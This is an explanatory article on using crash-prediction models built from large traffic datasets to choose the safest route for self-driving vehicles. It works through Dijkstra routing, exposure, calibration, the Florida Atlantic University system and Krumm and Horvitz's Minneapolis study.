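# Crash prediction from large traffic datasets as a guide to the safest route for self-driving vehicles

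## What it means to choose a route by predicted risk

Risk-based routing means choosing a vehicle's route by the predicted chance of a crash along it rather than by travel time or distance alone. Navigation software has long ranked routes by time. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built systems that use data on past crashes and traffic to predict where crashes are likely, and some have proposed using these systems for self-driving vehicles.

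A driver going between West Yorkshire and Cheshire, in northern England, can cross the hills by the Woodhead Pass, 33.1 miles in 64 minutes, or take the M60 and M62 motorways, 51 miles in 71 minutes. In *Could a 'safest' option on sat navs save lives?*, an article on a Cambridge University statistics site, TobyJ calculated the risk of death on each route from British figures for 2012. The risk was 0.192 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of dying) on the pass, which Google Maps had suggested, and 0.125 on the motorway route. The motorway route therefore took seven minutes longer but had a 35% lower risk of death. Nearly all of the difference comes from the type of road. The risk to a car occupant was 0.00564 micromorts per mile on rural main roads and 0.00098 on motorways. The 16 miles of rural road at the ends of the motorway route account for almost three quarters of its risk.

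Those figures are averages over a whole class of road and a whole year, so they are the same for a foggy night in January and a dry noon in June. TobyJ notes that some roads may be more than ten times as dangerous as the average for their class. A system that learned from past traffic might do better, but its predictions would have to be good enough to decide which of the two roads a driverless car should take on a particular trip at a particular hour.

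### Route and motion trajectory

Papers in this field use "trajectory" for two different decisions, the route and the motion trajectory. A route is the sequence of roads from origin to destination. Software chooses it before departure and may revise it every few minutes. A motion trajectory is the path and speed that the vehicle plans for its next few seconds, including how much room to leave a parked van and when to brake for a merging truck. The Woodhead question is about the route. Crash predictions can also influence the motion trajectory, such as by lowering the speed before a dangerous junction, but for these decisions the vehicle also has cameras and other sensors that directly detect what is on the road.

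SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels of driving automation, separates the two decisions in much the same way. Deciding when and where to go, and by which roads, is "strategic" effort. Changing lanes and choosing a speed are "tactical", and split-second corrections to steering and braking are "operational". The standard's "dynamic driving task" includes only tactical and operational effort, and the levels describe how much of that task the machine performs. A car can therefore reach the highest level and still leave the choice of route to someone else.

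The levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 4 the system does all the driving and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, but only within set limits, such as one part of a city or certain weather. Level 5 has no such limits, and the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. The routing literature often uses the phrase "fully autonomous", which is imprecise by this standard. SAE International reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5 and avoids "autonomous", partly because the word doesn't show whether a vehicle depends on outside help, as a car that takes its crash forecasts from a remote server would. Level 4 is enough for choosing routes by risk, because what matters there is that no human drives or supervises.

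Level 4 taxis already carry passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had opened its service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Baidu's Apollo Go runs cars with nobody at the wheel in Shenzhen and Dubai (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*). In these fleets, the passenger names a destination and the operator's software can pick the roads. Unlike a driver who distrusts the navigation screen, the passenger mostly cannot ignore the software's choice, so an error in the risk forecast would directly affect the route taken.

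### What crash risk, arrival time and clearance time each add

Crash risk is the probability that a vehicle crashes while driving a given route or road segment (the stretch between two junctions). A planner that takes this risk into account can choose a slower route over the fastest one if its predicted risk is lower.

The estimated time of arrival, or ETA, shows how much longer a lower-risk route would take. It also determines which crash-risk forecast applies to each road along the way. A car that sets off at 4:30 p.m. and reaches a bridge at 5:10 will meet rush-hour traffic there, perhaps in the dark, so the planner needs the bridge's forecast for 5:10, not 4:30.

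Clearance time is the time responders need to remove an incident and reopen the road. Suppose a crash has closed a road that is forecast to reopen in 45 minutes. A car 30 minutes away would wait 15 minutes, plus any delay from the queue, so a detour that adds 8 minutes would save time. A car an hour away can keep its route. The forecast is usable only if its makers state which event they measure clearance time from, since the crash, the first emergency call and the arrival of the first responder can be many minutes apart.

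Researchers in Florida proposed in 2016 to supply fully autonomous vehicles with predictions of crash risk, ETA and clearance time. Software of this kind is a predictive safety layer. It passes the predictions to the vehicle's route planner or motion planner, which still makes the decision.

### Segment costs and Dijkstra's algorithm

A route planner treats the road network as a graph in which junctions are nodes, road segments are links, and every link has a weight. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight between two nodes. *Advancements in accident-aware traffic management* (Zohir, Ismael and colleagues, 2025) still describes this algorithm and the related A* search as essential for finding routes, though machine-learning methods have gained ground. The weight can be any quantity that adds up along the route and is never negative, such as travel time or crash risk.

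Take a network of four junctions, with invented figures, and a car that has to get from A to D.

| Road segment | Driving time (minutes) | Crash risk (per million trips) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 6 |
| A–C | 6 | 2 |
| B–C | 3 | 1 |
| B–D | 5 | 2 |
| C–D | 7 | 6 |

The algorithm records the lowest total found so far from A to every other node. When it adds up crash risk, B starts at 6 and C at 2. C has the lowest total, so the algorithm fixes that total and tries the roads beyond C. Reaching B through C gives 2 + 1 = 3, which replaces the 6, and reaching D through C gives 2 + 6 = 8. B now has the lowest total of the remaining nodes. Going from there to D gives 3 + 2 = 5, which replaces the 8, and the search ends. The safest route is A–C–B–D, with a crash risk of 5 in a million and a driving time of 14 minutes. The same procedure applied to minutes gives A–B–D, which takes 9 minutes and has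 a crash risk of 8 in a million.

Strictly speaking, probabilities do not add. The car completes its route safely only if it gets through every segment, so the chance of a crash is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃),

where each p is the crash risk on one segment. For risks this small the correction is trivial, about eight in a trillion on the safest route above. Krumm and Horvitz (2017), in *Risk-Aware Planning*, use the exact formula and still find the safest route with Dijkstra's algorithm. The formula does assume that what happens on one segment is independent of what happens on the next, and a worn tire, which goes along for the whole trip, breaks that assumption.

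A detour onto less dangerous roads is safer overall only up to a certain length, which Krumm and Horvitz work out. If the segments of the longer route are half as dangerous as those of the shorter one, the longer route remains safer until it has about twice as many segments. If they are a third as dangerous, the limit is about three times as many. On the English trip, the motorway route has about 42% of the pass's risk of death per mile, so it would stay safer up to roughly 2.4 times the length. It is only about 1.5 times as long, well within that limit.

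Few people want the safest route no matter how long it takes, so a planner can combine travel time and risk by counting each one-in-a-million chance of a crash as a certain number of minutes. At one minute, the fast route in the example totals 9 + 8 = 17 and the safe route 14 + 5 = 19, so the car takes the fast route. At two minutes, the totals are 25 and 24, so it takes the safe route. The choice changes at 1 minute 40 seconds.

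We cannot learn from a dataset what that exchange rate between time and risk should be. A reader of TobyJ's article pointed out that for someone with 60 years left to live, the extra 0.067 micromorts on the Woodhead Pass is an expected loss of about two minutes of life, while the pass saves seven minutes of driving. TobyJ replied that time spent driving and time spent dead are not quite comparable, and that the calculation should also include injuries and weeks in hospital. The reader's arithmetic is right, but it also leaves out the people in the other car. For a driverless taxi, a faster route does not always save a passenger time, because the taxi may be empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the share of Waymo's miles with no passenger aboard at nearly half. An empty car could take the slower road and the delay would affect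 only the operator, unless the extra miles put other people at risk.

### Traffic data and exposure

Crash predictions usually start with police reports, which give the time and place of each crash and often its severity. Minor crashes may never be reported to the police. Traffic counts give the number of vehicles on a road, but cities count traffic on only some roads, so researchers estimate the rest, for example from counts on nearby roads. Detectors in or beside the road, including cameras and laser scanners, continuously record vehicles passing fixed points. These records help predict arrival times and detect stopped traffic. Weather stations add data on rain, snow and visibility, typically hourly.

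Phones and cars provide data on the roads between the detectors. The National Academies' *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data to Enhance Safety Analysis* (2025) compares the main kinds. Phone companies' billing records locate a phone only to the nearest cell tower, which is too coarse to place it on a particular street. Smartphone apps record coordinates and speed. Connected vehicles can upload much more, including braking and windshield-wiper use, and their sensors are more robust than a phone's. But these vehicles are disproportionately new models, and their records largely miss people on foot or on bicycles. Braking records are useful because hard braking can serve as a surrogate measure, a frequent event used in place of crashes where there are too few crashes to learn from.

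Crash reports alone are a poor guide to danger, because more traffic leads to more crashes. Imagine two roads of equal length. Last year, Mill Road had 40 crashes and carried 20 million vehicles, while Hill Road had 10 crashes and carried 2 million. Mill Road had four times as many crashes, but only 2 per million vehicles, compared with 5 per million on Hill Road, so a car choosing between them should take Mill Road.

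The number of vehicles in this example is the exposure, the amount of driving behind a crash count. Researchers measure it in trips or vehicle miles, and the choice can change the ranking of roads of unequal length. Krumm and Horvitz apply the same division hour by hour. If a segment has one crash in an hour and 500 vehicles pass, each vehicle had a 1-in-500 chance of crashing. Any error in the traffic count therefore carries over into the risk estimate. If only 250 vehicles passed, the true risk was twice as high. The result is also an average over everyone who drove there, including drunk and speeding drivers, so a driverless car's risk may differ.

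### Measuring a crash prediction

Most road segments, in most hours, have no crash. Du, Dash and colleagues (2023) name this imbalance as one of the field's unresolved problems in *Safety in Traffic Management Systems*, a survey of recent safety research. The imbalance makes accuracy almost useless as a measure. If 100 out of 10,000 segment-hours (one segment during one hour) had a crash, a model that never predicts a crash would be right 99% of the time.

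Suppose a better model raises 500 alarms and 80 of them are correct. Its *recall*, the share of crashes that it caught, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct, is 80 out of 500, or 16%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of crash-free segment-hours that set off an alarm, is 420 out of 9,900, or about 4%. Precision depends heavily on how common crashes are in the test data. If a researcher tested this same model on equal numbers of segment-hours with and without crashes, as some do, its precision would be about 95%.

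Lowering the alarm threshold catches more crashes but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The *area under the ROC curve* is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen crash hour a higher score than a randomly chosen crash-free one. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

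A model that ranks risks well can still give inaccurate probabilities. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 1% of the segment-hours with a predicted 1% chance of a crash should have one. Krumm and Horvitz explain that a model trained on equal numbers of crash and crash-free examples will greatly overestimate the chance of a crash everywhere. They correct for this by scaling the predictions down until the expected number of crashes matches the city's historical number.

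In the four-junction network, if a model made every risk ten times too high, a planner minimizing risk alone would still choose the safest route, and the model's area under the curve would not change. But the blended planner would start taking the detour when each one-in-a-million chance of a crash was weighted as 10 seconds of travel time, instead of 1 minute 40 seconds, and would lengthen trips to avoid danger that is mostly not there. The problem is worse with a risk score, which ranks roads without giving probabilities. Two segments with a score of 3 are not necessarily as dangerous together as one with a score of 6, so the total that Dijkstra's algorithm minimizes may not measure actual danger.

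Researchers can compute all of these measures offline, on recorded or simulated data, without rerouting any vehicles. Such tests are cheap and safe, but they don't show how the model would perform in traffic. Du and colleagues found that some of the models they surveyed had performed well only in simulation, with limited evidence of successful use on real roads.

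## Florida: one system for crashes, arrival times and clearance times

In 2016 Hamzah Al Najada and Imad Mahgoub of Florida Atlantic University combined predictions of crashes, arrival times and clearance times in one system and proposed using it to choose routes for autonomous vehicles. They tested it on recorded data and altered copies of that data, not on the road. Their laboratory's publication list (Florida Atlantic University, *Publications*, 2025) includes three conference papers by the pair between September and December 2016. The September paper was about mining crash records, the October paper about autonomous vehicles, and the December paper about a system that runs on live traffic data.

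Al Najada and Mahgoub's October paper, *Autonomous vehicles safe-optimal trajectory selection based on big data analysis* (2016), proposed choosing a vehicle's "trajectory" according to preferences the user sets in advance. "Trajectory" here means a route, since arrival and clearance times are of little use for planning the next few seconds. According to *A Systematic Literature Review about the impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Nascimento, Vismari and colleagues, 2019), the method uses lightweight algorithms and relies on predicted accidents, estimated arrival time and clearance time, and Al Najada and Mahgoub simulated it on available data.

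Nascimento and colleagues sorted 59 papers on AI and vehicle safety by whether each treated AI as reducing danger or adding to it. All 13 papers on navigation and control, including the one from Florida, treated AI as reducing danger. But a route planner can easily add to the danger by using a wrong forecast and sending the car down the more dangerous of two roads.

### From crash records to a revised arrival time

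In the September paper, *Big vehicular traffic Data mining* (2016), Al Najada and Mahgoub compared five classifiers, models that sort records into categories, using 146,322 accident records and 194,477 casualty records. Because some categories were much rarer than others, they used bagging, which trains copies of a model on different random samples and combines their votes, and they judged the results by several measures. Their stated aims were to forecast accidents and to predict their severity and the driver's age and sex, to help people who write traffic rules. A model can learn which crashes are severe from crash records alone, but to learn how likely a crash is, it also needs data from hours without crashes.

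The December paper, *Anticipation and alert system of congestion and accidents in VANET* (2016), added live traffic data. A VANET, or vehicular ad hoc network, is a radio network in which vehicles exchange messages with each other and with roadside equipment. According to the paper's abstract, the system takes in data streamed from vehicles and average speeds from roadside detectors. Its accident records come from District 4 of the Florida Department of Transportation, which covers the coast around Fort Lauderdale and West Palm Beach.

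Al Najada and Mahgoub first divided the roadway into segments based on the available infrastructure and the factors behind secondary accidents (crashes that an earlier crash helps to cause, such as a collision at the back of the queue). The segments therefore need not run from one junction to the next. It helps if the boundaries follow the detectors, because each segment then has its own speed reading.

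A linear regression model estimates the arrival time. It multiplies each input, such as the current average speed, by a weight fitted to past trips and adds up the results. Two classifiers then predict accidents and congestion.

One of them is naive Bayes, which starts from the overall crash rate and adjusts it for each observed condition. Suppose one segment-hour in 1,000 has a crash. Rain falls in 20% of the crash hours and 8% of the others, so rain multiplies the odds of a crash by 2.5. Traffic is slow in 30% of the crash hours and 10% of the others, so slow traffic multiplies the odds by 3. For a wet hour with slow traffic, the model multiplies the odds by both factors, which gives about 7.5 crashes per 1,000 segment-hours.

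The method is "naive" because it assumes the conditions are independent of one another, given whether a crash occurred. But rain slows traffic, so the model may be counting the same evidence twice. If slow traffic adds no information on a wet day, the correct figure is 2.5 per 1,000, a third of the model's answer. The model would still rank wet hours above dry ones, but its probabilities would be poorly calibrated.

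The other classifier, a distributed random forest, can avoid this mistake. It combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the records. A tree splits its records by one condition after another, such as whether it is raining and then whether the average speed is below 40 mph, so it can learn that slow traffic matters on dry days but hardly at all on wet ones. "Distributed" means that several computers share the work of growing the trees. The abstract does not report how the two classifiers compared.

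If an accident or congestion occurs, the system predicts the clearance time and revises the ETA. The abstract does not define when clearance time starts. Waiting for an actual event before revising the ETA makes sense, because a forecast alone barely changes it. A 1% chance of a crash that would delay the car by 40 minutes adds 24 seconds to the expected journey time, but once the crash has happened, the delay is the full 40 minutes. The car will also reach every later segment 40 minutes late, so a planner should look up the crash forecasts for those segments again, using the new arrival times.

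### The lambda architecture, Spark and Kafka

Training a forest on years of records can take hours, but a car approaching an exit needs a prediction within seconds. Al Najada and Mahgoub therefore used a lambda architecture, which sends incoming data to two layers. The slow layer stores all the data and periodically retrains the models on the whole history, while the fast layer applies the latest model to new data as they arrive.

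Al Najada's doctoral dissertation, *Real-time traffic incidents prediction in vehicular networks using big data analytics* (2018), describes the software, which uses three open-source tools. Kafka receives messages from many sources and keeps them in an ordered log, so a program that fails can restart and pick up where it stopped. Spark divides a large calculation among many computers, which suits the retraining. Spark Streaming divides the live flow of messages into small batches and processes each batch as it arrives.

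Suppose the average speed at a detector drops from 62 to 35 mph at 5:02 p.m. The reading enters Kafka's log, and Spark Streaming combines it with recent readings from the same segment. The model that Spark trained overnight then produces a new crash forecast, and the system sends it to approaching vehicles. According to the dissertation's abstract, the messages can travel by cellular network, dedicated short-range radio or a mix of the two. The slow layer also stores the reading for the next round of training.

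This design requires engineers to maintain two programs that should treat the same data identically. If the training program averages speeds over five minutes and the live program over one, the model will receive inputs unlike those it learned from. The model in the fast layer also learns nothing new between training runs. A lane closure that began this morning will show up in the speeds straight away, but the model won't have learned how that closure affects crashes.

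### Choosing a route by user preference

According to the dissertation's abstract, the system uses the user's preferences to create "optimal and safe trajectories" for autonomous vehicles. The abstract does not include the rule for selecting a trajectory. One possible rule is the combination of time and risk described earlier, with the user setting how much extra time to accept for a given reduction in risk.

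*Navigation Application with Safety Features*, a study from outside the Florida group, has a rule of this kind. For each road segment, the rule multiplies the predicted number of accidents of each type by their cost, adds up the results and divides by average daily traffic to give a risk index. The driver's safety preference sets the weight on the route's total index. On a trip from Scioto Downs to Delaware, Ohio, a weight of zero, which ignores risk, gave an expected travel time of 42 minutes and a total index of 161.86. The test also included a weight of 0.2. Few passengers would know how to choose between 0 and 0.2, because the index is a risk score and not a probability.

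A time limit is easier to understand. The user asks for the safest route that takes no more than, say, 12 minutes. The four-junction network used earlier to illustrate Dijkstra's algorithm has four possible routes from A to D:

| Route | Driving time (minutes) | Crash risk (per million trips) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–D | 9 | 8 |
| A–C–D | 13 | 8 |
| A–C–B–D | 14 | 5 |
| A–B–C–D | 14 | 13 |

With a limit of 12 minutes, the car has to take A–B–D. Raising the limit to 15 minutes lets it take A–C–B–D, which cuts its crash risk from 8 to 5 in a million.

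Dijkstra's algorithm cannot apply such a limit without changes. When it minimizes risk, it keeps only the safest way to reach B, which goes through C and takes 9 minutes, and discards the direct road, which takes 4. The last stretch to D takes another 5 minutes, so the remaining route takes 14 minutes and breaks the 12-minute limit, and the algorithm has already discarded the only route that meets it. The planner therefore has to keep both ways of reaching B, because one is safer and the other faster. On a city map, the number of such alternatives can grow quickly. Computing a few candidate routes first and choosing among them takes less computation but may miss a better route.

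Passengers in driverless taxis may eventually get this kind of choice. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 Waymo document titled "User-controlled route selection for autonomous vehicles". But a passenger's choice also affects people outside the car, so an operator might reasonably refuse to let someone save two minutes by taking a road where the car is more likely to hit a cyclist.

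### What the Florida tests measured

For the dissertation, Al Najada combined seven years of traffic and incident data from District 4, then altered these records to reflect how connected vehicles would change their behavior. The evidence on connected vehicles therefore depends on assumptions about cars that the detectors had not recorded. The tests ran on the university's high-performance computing cluster and on a single virtual machine. According to the abstract, the system can predict incidents with little delay between receiving data and producing an answer, but the abstract gives no figures for that delay or for the accuracy of the predictions.

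Low latency matters, but reducing it beyond a certain point does little to improve the choice of route. At 65 mph a car covers a mile in about 55 seconds, so if the exits are a mile apart, a two- or three-second wait for an answer will rarely make the car miss one. Processing latency also excludes the time before anyone reports a crash or a detector registers the slowdown, which may be much longer.

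Neither low latency nor accurate classification shows that a vehicle sent along the chosen route would crash less. A classifier can do well in a test for reasons that don't help a route planner. If every road in a region had five times as many crashes at 5 p.m. as at 3 a.m., a model using only the time of day would rank crash hours above crash-free ones much better than chance. But it would give all roads the same score at 5 p.m., so it couldn't help a car leaving then choose between two of them.

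Predicting a crash on a segment also differs from predicting a crash for one vehicle. The forecast for the whole segment suits predicting delays, since any crash can block the road. To choose the safer route, the planner has to divide that forecast by exposure, as with Mill Road and Hill Road earlier. This step does not appear in the abstracts of the December paper and the dissertation. Even with it, the only direct check would be to count crashes among vehicles that followed the system's advice.

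### Later work on severity and traffic flow

The Florida group developed parts of the system further in later papers. *Real-Time Incident Clearance Time Prediction Using Traffic Data* (Al Najada and Mahgoub, 2017) covers clearance time separately. In 2018 they published a paper with a colleague, I. Mohammed, on predicting the density and average speed of clusters of vehicles on highways.

Hani Alnami, a doctoral student of Mahgoub's, then worked with both of them on crash severity and traffic flow, the subjects of two conference papers in 2021. Alnami (2022), in *Real-time Highway Traffic Flow and Accident Severity Prediction in Cluster-Based Vehicular Networks*, used eight years of state data on Interstate 95 to predict how severe an accident is, so that emergency centers could send the right number of vehicles. A severity forecast might also improve a clearance-time forecast, since a serious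 crash usually takes longer to clear. To choose a route before any crash has happened, the planner would instead need the chance that a crash on a given road would kill or injure someone.

To predict traffic flow, Alnami trained decision trees and random forests on three years of records and validated them on the fourth. This is a fairer test than holding back random hours from all four years. With random hours, the model could learn from traffic at 4 p.m. and 6 p.m. and then be tested on 5 p.m. the same day, but a system on the road can't use data from later hours.

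Alnami then distributed the training, giving each highway segment, with its cluster of vehicles, its own random forest. Traffic patterns differ from segment to segment, so Alnami also built a global model to improve predictions of abnormal flows, such as those after an incident. This design avoids processing all the data in one place, which Alnami argues makes the system easier to expand and better for privacy. The system also replaces the lambda architecture with a kappa architecture, which has only the streaming path. To retrain a model, engineers replay the stored stream through the same program that handles live data, so they no longer have to keep two programs consistent.

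Alnami reports high accuracy for abnormal flows, using several measures of error. The choice of measure is important because abnormal hours are rare but matter most to a planner. Suppose one model misses the true flow by 10 vehicles in each of four hours, and another is exactly right for three hours but misses by 40 in the fourth, when a crash blocks the road. The mean absolute error is 10 for both. The root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, is 10 for the first model and 20 for the second.

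The severity study covers only Interstate 95. Models of a single highway can help a planner anticipate trouble there, but deciding whether the car should leave the highway also requires forecasts for the streets it would take instead.

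## Minneapolis: the probability of a crash on a single trip

The Florida forecasts cover all the vehicles on a road segment together. Krumm and Horvitz, at Microsoft Research, instead estimated the chance that one car crashes on one trip, then searched the map of Minneapolis for the routes that minimize it. They meant the routes for human drivers, who would choose among several with different driving times and crash probabilities. A driverless taxi could use the same estimates to choose a route without showing them to anyone.

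The city supplied reports of 15,401 crashes from January 2013 to June 2015, about 17 a day or 0.7 an hour. Its data left out crashes on the federal highways that run through Minneapolis, so Krumm and Horvitz ignored those highways when computing routes.

### Estimating traffic on uncounted roads

The city also had hourly traffic counts for 939 roads. These records give the year, weekday and hour but no date, so nobody can tell whether a count comes from a snowy day or a dry one. For roads with counts, Krumm and Horvitz used the count from the nearest year and weekday. For all other roads, they trained a boosted forest to estimate the counts. A boosted forest is a series of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

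The forest has 500 trees and 65 inputs. Five inputs describe the hour and the road, such as its speed limit and number of lanes. The other 60 give four facts about each of 15 nearby roads that do have counts: its traffic, its distance, and how its number of lanes and speed limit differ from those of the road in question.

On roads held out of the training data, the traffic estimates closely matched the real counts, with an R² of 0.977 (1 is a perfect fit). But R² depends mostly on accuracy on the busy roads. An error of 100 vehicles hardly matters on a road that carries 4,000 an hour, but on a street that carries 200 it can double the calculated risk per vehicle. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of crash rates on Ohio's roads, measured fit on a logarithmic scale, which reflects percentage errors. Its traffic models and an earlier one reached an R² of between 0.65 and 0.88, though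 these are only loosely comparable because they predicted daily traffic across a whole state. Ohio had counts for nearly all its major roads but few of its local ones. If the same was true of Minneapolis, a test on counted roads is weak evidence of accuracy on the residential streets that a safest route might use.

### Classifying crash hours

Krumm and Horvitz trained a second boosted forest to predict crashes. Each training example is one road segment during one hour. They used the 15,401 crashes and an equal number of crash-free examples drawn at random from across the map and the study period. The 29 inputs include the traffic estimate, the road's layout and slope, the weather, the position of the sun, and the homes and businesses along the segment.

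They tested the classifier by ten-fold cross-validation, each time training it on nine tenths of the examples and testing it on the rest. It caught 77.5% of the crash hours, and 79% of its alarms were correct (its precision), though most would be false at real crash frequencies. The area under the ROC curve was 0.863, meaning the classifier ranked a random crash hour above a random crash-free one about 86% of the time.

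That is a good score for a somewhat easy task. Many random segment-hours fall on empty side streets in the middle of the night, and traffic alone would separate most of those from crash hours. The trees used traffic more than any other input. The next step divides by traffic to get the risk per vehicle, and the paper does not measure how well this figure ranks roads.

After traffic, the trees used a segment's length and average slope most. They used snow depth only about a seventh as often as traffic, which is surprising for Minneapolis but doesn't show that snow is harmless, since there is none on the ground for much of the year. Length and slope may rank high partly because they identify particular streets where crashes had happened. Their precise values are almost unique to each segment, and the trees could create a branch for a single example. Identifying streets this way helps if the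 same streets stay dangerous, but the cross-validation may overstate how well the classifier works on streets outside the training data, because one street can appear in both the training and the test data.

### From a crash hour to one car's risk

Let *c* be the classifier's output for a segment-hour and *v* the number of vehicles on the segment in that hour. Krumm and Horvitz divide *c* by *v* to get the risk per vehicle, then correct for the balanced training data with a scale factor ρ:

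p = ρ × c / v

They choose ρ for each hour so that the predictions match *a*, the average number of crashes in the city at that hour on that weekday. The printed equation sets the sum of *p* over all segments equal to *a*. But *p* is the risk to one vehicle, so that sum is the number of crashes to expect if each segment carried a single car. To get the city's total, we must multiply each *p* by *v*, the number of vehicles on its segment, before summing. Since *v* × *p* = ρ × *c*, the correct ρ is *a* divided by the sum of the *c* values.

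Imagine a city with only two segments and an average of 0.006 crashes in the hour:

| | Busy road | Side street |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier output (c) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Vehicles in the hour (v) | 400 | 100 |
| Risk per million vehicles, equation as printed | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Risk per million vehicles, weighted by traffic | 10 | 20 |
| Risk per million vehicles, converted through odds | 12.9 | 8.6 |

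The printed equation implies 1.2 crashes in the hour, which is 200 times too many. Weighting by traffic gives the right total. Either way, the side street is twice as risky as the busy road, because ρ is the same for every segment in a given hour. The safest route therefore stays the same, as it did with the tenfold error in the four-junction network, but a planner that weighs risk against driving time, or compares one hour with another, could choose wrongly.

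The error is probably only in the printed equation. According to the paper, c / v goes up to roughly 0.01 and *p* to roughly one in a million, so ρ is about 1 in 10,000. With 0.7 crashes an hour, Minneapolis would need at least 700,000 road segments for the printed equation to hold, which is more than it has residents. For the weighted version, it would need at least 7,000, which is plausible. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that the program weighted by traffic.

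Multiplying *c* by a constant causes another problem, which can change the ranking. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) studies models trained on all the positive examples and only a fraction of the negative ones. The true odds of an event, p / (1 − p), are the model's odds multiplied by that fraction. In the two-segment city, the output of 0.8 for the busy road means odds of 4, and the output of 0.4 for the side street means odds of 0.67. A crash is therefore six times as likely on the busy road as on the side street, whereas simple scaling makes it only twice as likely. Since the busy road has four times the traffic, its risk per vehicle is 1.5 times that of the side street, as the last row of the table shows. Simple scaling would make it half that of the side street, so the car would take the more dangerous road.

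High outputs tend to belong to busy roads, so this error would generally make busy roads look too safe. Treating estimated traffic as if it were measured may have the same effect, because errors in the estimates weaken the apparent link between traffic and crashes. In a simulation in *Beyond Empirical Bayes*, crashes rose with traffic to the power 0.7, but a model that first estimated the missing traffic and then treated it as known gave a power of 0.39. In that simulation, a road with ten times the traffic of another has half the risk per vehicle, but the biased model would estimate a quarter. The Minneapolis classifier is a different kind of model, so its error may differ in size.

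Converting through odds is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate on its own balanced data, and a high area under the curve doesn't guarantee that they are. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained forests on five datasets with and without discarding most of the common class. Discarding raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186, while the area under the curve fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. Liu recommends recalibrating such models on data held back from training. Krumm and Horvitz matched only the city's total, which can be right even if the figure for every road is wrong.

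Matching the total also removes much of the effect of the weather. The target *a* is the average for that hour and weekday in all weathers, so the predictions for an icy Tuesday morning add up to the same number of crashes as those for a dry one. Ice can only shift risk from one road to another in this model, so a fleet operator could not use the forecast to decide whether to keep its cars off the road.

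### How much longer a safer route can be

For a route with any number of segments, the formula given earlier for three becomes

p(route) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the segments. Dijkstra's algorithm, however, adds weights instead of multiplying them. *SafeRNet* (2018), a design for routing connected vehicles, solves this by giving each road a weight of −log(1 − pᵢ). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the route with the lowest total is the safest one. Krumm and Horvitz compare the route probabilities directly and keep a running sum of the logarithms to avoid rounding errors.

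The same formula shows when a detour is worth taking. Suppose the short route has *n* segments, each with crash risk *p*. The long route has *s* times as many, each with risk γp, where γ is less than 1. The two are equally safe when

(1 − p)ⁿ = (1 − γp)ˢⁿ

Taking logarithms cancels *n* and leaves

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − γp)

For very small risks, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so *s* is about 1/γ. This gives the earlier rule that a detour whose segments are half as dangerous is safer up to about twice the length of the short route. The rule fails only at unrealistically high risks. For example, if each segment of the short route had a 90% chance of a crash, the limit would be 3.9 times the length.

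### The 100 test trips

Krumm and Horvitz picked 100 pairs of start and end points and computed the fastest and the safest route between them at three hours of Tuesday, January 20, 2015. The averages were:

| Hour | Fastest route (minutes) | Crash risk (per million trips) | Safest route (minutes) | Crash risk (per million trips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 13.1 | 9.8 | 20.7 | 4.7 |
| 8 a.m. | 13.1 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 6.0 |
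| 6 p.m. | 13.1 | 6.2 | 24.8 | 3.1 |
| All three | 13.1 | 8.9 | 22.5 | 4.6 |

On average, the safest route took 1.69 times as long as the fastest route and had 0.53 times the crash risk. Its risk per minute of driving was therefore a little under a third of the fastest route's, so by the rule above it could have taken about three times as long as the fastest route before their crash risks were equal.

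The fastest route takes 13.1 minutes at every hour because Krumm and Horvitz calculated driving times from distances and speed limits, without congestion, turns or traffic lights. In rush hour the main roads may be much slower, so a detour on side streets would add less time. Stop signs on those streets would lengthen the detour. The 1.69 is therefore a ratio of idealized times and could be too high or too low.

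The estimated crash risks look low. At an assumed average of 30 mph, a 13.1-minute trip covers 6.6 miles, so 8.9 crashes per million trips is about 1.4 per million miles. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* gives averages of 4.8 to 5.9 crashes per million vehicle miles for different classes of Ohio road, excluding interstates and other freeways. Part of the gap may come from differences in crash reporting, and the Ohio averages give a quiet lane the same weight as a main road. Still, the Minneapolis probabilities could be several times too low. A vehicle's chance of being in a crash is higher still, because many crashes involve two vehicles. If two of the 100 cars on a street collide, each car's chance was 2 in 100, but dividing one crash by 100 cars gives 1 in 100. Krumm and Horvitz note that knowing the number of vehicles in each crash would improve their estimates.

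### A compromise that costs 30 seconds

Few passengers would accept nine extra minutes on a 13-minute trip, so Krumm and Horvitz also minimized a blend of risk and time:

cost = α × β × p(route) + (1 − α) × T

Here *T* is the driving time and α runs from 0, which gives the fastest route, to 1, which gives the safest. The constant β puts crash probability and driving time on a similar scale, since a probability of 0.00001 would otherwise be negligible next to a driving time of several hundred seconds. The paper suggests setting β to a route's driving time divided by its crash risk. This has to be one fixed reference route, because if the planner recalculated β for every route, β × p(route) would equal *T* and crash risk would no longer affect the choice of route.

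On one trip, the fastest route took 11.7 minutes with a crash risk of 13.8 per million, and the safest took about 1.5 times as long with half the risk. A third route took 12.2 minutes with a risk of 9.1 per million, so it cut the risk by 34% compared with the fastest route and added only 30 seconds. Switching from the third route to the safest would add more than five minutes and lower the risk by only about another 2 per million.

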